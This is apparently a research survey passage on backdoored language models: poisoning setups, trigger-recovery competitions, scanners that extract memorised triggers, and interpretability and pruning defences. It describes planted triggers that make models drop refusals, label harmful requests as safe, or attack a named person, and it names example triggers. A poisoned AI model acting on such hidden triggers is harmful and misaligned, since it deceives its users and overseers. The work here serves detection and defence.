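In a 2024 competition, participants looked for a single string that would disable a model's safety training for any request. The organisers trained five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on human judgements of which answers were safer (Rando, Croce and colleagues, *Competition Report*, 2024). They poisoned 25% of the judgements so that harmful answers counted as better when the request ended in a secret string. A separate model, trained on unpoisoned judgements, gave lower scores to more harmful answers.

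The table compares each planted trigger with the most effective string from the 12 teams. The scores for random strings come from a different set of requests.

| Planted trigger | No string | Random strings | Planted trigger's score | Best submitted string's score | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | −7.0 | None |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Some of the same punctuation |
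| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 | Contains "L4bb" |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −7.1 | None |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −7.3 | Lacks only the "!" |

The team that almost recovered the last trigger also found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Recovery went much better than in 2023, largely because participants could compare the five models. All five came from the same base model, so the embeddings of a planted trigger's tokens differed unusually strongly from those of the same tokens in the other four. The two best teams used this to narrow their search. The organisers had also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. A defender will rarely have four other versions of the same model with different backdoors.

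The third-placed team didn't compare the models in this way. Its strings scored between −4.8 and −6.1 on the first four models but had little in common with the planted triggers. On the fourth model, the best string shared no token with the planted trigger and had a stronger effect. Rando and colleagues call this the only submission that beat a planted trigger, although their leaderboard lists another for the same model, which scored −6.0.

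These strings could be alternative triggers or ordinary jailbreaks, which bypass safety training without a backdoor. It's unclear which, because the competition included no unpoisoned model. One team happened to provide a partial control by submitting the same username-like string for every model. The string scored −3.8 on the first model and between 0.2 and 2.3 on the others. Random strings also lowered the first model's score more than the others'. That model may have learned to respond to many strings besides its trigger, or its safety training may have been weaker.

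### Recovering triggers from memorised training data

A defender can avoid searching all possible strings if the model outputs its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave poisoned models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. Each of 12 small Phi-4 models produced 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Some outputs closely reproduced training examples, and the examples reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

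Microsoft's scanner collects phrases that recur in such outputs and tests whether each one behaves as a trigger should, by making the model's output more predictable, changing that output a great deal, and receiving little attention from the rest of the prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most models with insecure-code backdoors. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

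The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger and found that a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens, while the Phi-4 models tolerated less variation. The researchers saw no clear pattern with model size.

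Triggers defined by meaning may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports sampling 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it tested the scanner's premise but not the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoor did and looked inside the model for triggers of this kind. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

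### Planted triggers among ordinary jailbreaks

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of backdoored models with clean twins. They fine-tuned six language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to produce about 800 backdoored models and a clean twin for every configuration. For most backdoored models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and many used the single word "pls" as the trigger.

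Searches that optimised a string never recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, which is unsurprising because they rewarded any string that made the model comply. Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, adding each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranking the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

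However, the researchers had put the planted trigger in the list and tried every token at the position used in training. The test therefore shows that the trigger often stands out, but not that a defender would find it. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues also measured a quantity σ₁ inside the model. It describes how strongly a change in the input affects the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. For a candidate string c, they computed

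ρ(c) = σ₁ with c added / σ₁ without c

If a trigger bypasses the part of the model that produces refusals, ρ should be low. Discarding strings with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the effective jailbreaks but kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper also gives a threshold of 0.70, so it is unclear how well a threshold fixed in advance would work.

A low ρ doesn't prove that somebody planted the string, either. One Llama model learned its backdoor from phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden". The attacker hadn't planted "Donald Trump" or "Barack Obama", but these names triggered the backdoor behavior up to 97% of the time, with ρ between 0.14 and 0.22, apparently through the same backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words unlike the planted trigger can elicit harmful answers.

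### Manipulating a backdoored model without its trigger

Some of these models were easy to manipulate with almost any added token. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the median token other than the trigger produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe".

For the strongest backdoor in each setting, the next table shows the percentage of prompts that produced the attacker's behaviour, first without the trigger and then with it.

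| Behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 11, 38 | 13, 22 | 1, 64 | 23, 82 | 45, 79 | 0, 40 |
| Labels harmful requests safe | 13, 100 | 1, 100 | 14, 100 | 1, 15 | 0, 70 | 8, 96 |
| Writes in a very negative tone | 2, 83 | 1, 85 | 2, 5 | 1, 71 | 3, 75 | 1, 8 |
| Criticises one named person | 0, 95 | 0, 63 | 3, 92 | 0, 97 | 0, 55 | 0, 100 |

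With no added token, the strongest labelling backdoor in the Qwen 4B model gave the wrong label only 1% of the time. If that is the same model, it had learned to respond to nearly any extra token, not just "pls". The training data could easily have caused this, because it paired requests containing "pls" with the same requests without it and had no examples that taught the model to ignore other additions. Image attacks that make a backdoor more selective, such as BELT, add counterexamples of this kind.

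Without their triggers, most of the models behaved much like clean ones, but the 8B and 12B models with backdoors against refusal answered 23% and 45% of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues consider such broad weakness a useful warning even when a defender can't find the trigger. But fine-tuning without poison might also weaken refusals, so a high rate of harmful answers suggests a backdoor only if it exceeds the rate for a model fine-tuned the same way without poison.

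Backdoors also changed some answers unrelated to the trigger. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed from the matching clean model's by up to 10%. Backdoors that targeted refusal lowered accuracy, while those that changed the model's tone or its view of a person raised it. On three other general tests, accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's.

### Shared machinery

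Planted triggers can rely on parts of a language model that also serve ordinary purposes. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output to another language. They identified the ten attention heads (units that move information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten that normally encode the output language. The two sets shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either set. In a model with several hundred heads, two random sets of ten would rarely share any.

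Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, made a model produce French or German text without the backdoor's trigger by switching on selected internal features. Switching on these features doesn't necessarily activate the backdoor, because features that represent French should have a similar effect in a clean model that knows French.

The TrojAI programme's final report has a chapter on natural trojans in language models, but it tests only planted ones. Reese and colleagues compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two poisoned versions, one with the trigger "thick" and the other with "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model for which it was the trigger than in the other two. The model poisoned with the other trigger is a useful control because it shows that poisoning alone doesn't draw attention to the word. However, the test used only five prompts per trigger.

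This seems to conflict with the low attention to the trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. But they measured attention from the rest of the prompt, and a model's reply may still depend heavily on the trigger.

### Image-model findings tested on language models

Of the findings from image models, alternative triggers have been the easiest to reproduce in language models, as the partial triggers and the politicians' names show. Evidence on changes to the weights is more mixed. Hughes and colleagues pruned either half of a model's attention heads or half of its other main layers. This cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusal from about 21% to 10% and 7% respectively, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that make the tone negative, the success rate fell proportionally less, from 46% to about 26%, with a similar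 loss of general knowledge.

At 90% pruning, the negative-tone rate rose to between 61% and 81%, but the models' knowledge scores were no better than chance, so the language model that judged the tone may have misclassified broken text. None of these tests used adversarial weight changes like those of Wu and Wang, which expose some backdoors in image models without using the trigger.

Adversarial training can also fail to remove backdoors from language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. Du and colleagues' trap tokens are a language-model version of the trapdoor defence. RAP tested the stability of triggered inputs on text classifiers.

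The competitions and *ToxScreen* leave the central questions about adversarial attacks open. Both searched for a chosen kind of output, as targeted attacks do, so they can't show whether untargeted attacks tend to activate the backdoor. To test this, researchers could search a backdoored model and its clean twin for strings that cause any abnormal output, then count how many produce the implanted behaviour. They could also compare how many search steps a successful attack takes on each model. To test the effect of natural corruption, they could misspell or rephrase prompts that contain no trigger and check whether the backdoored model makes more errors than its twin.
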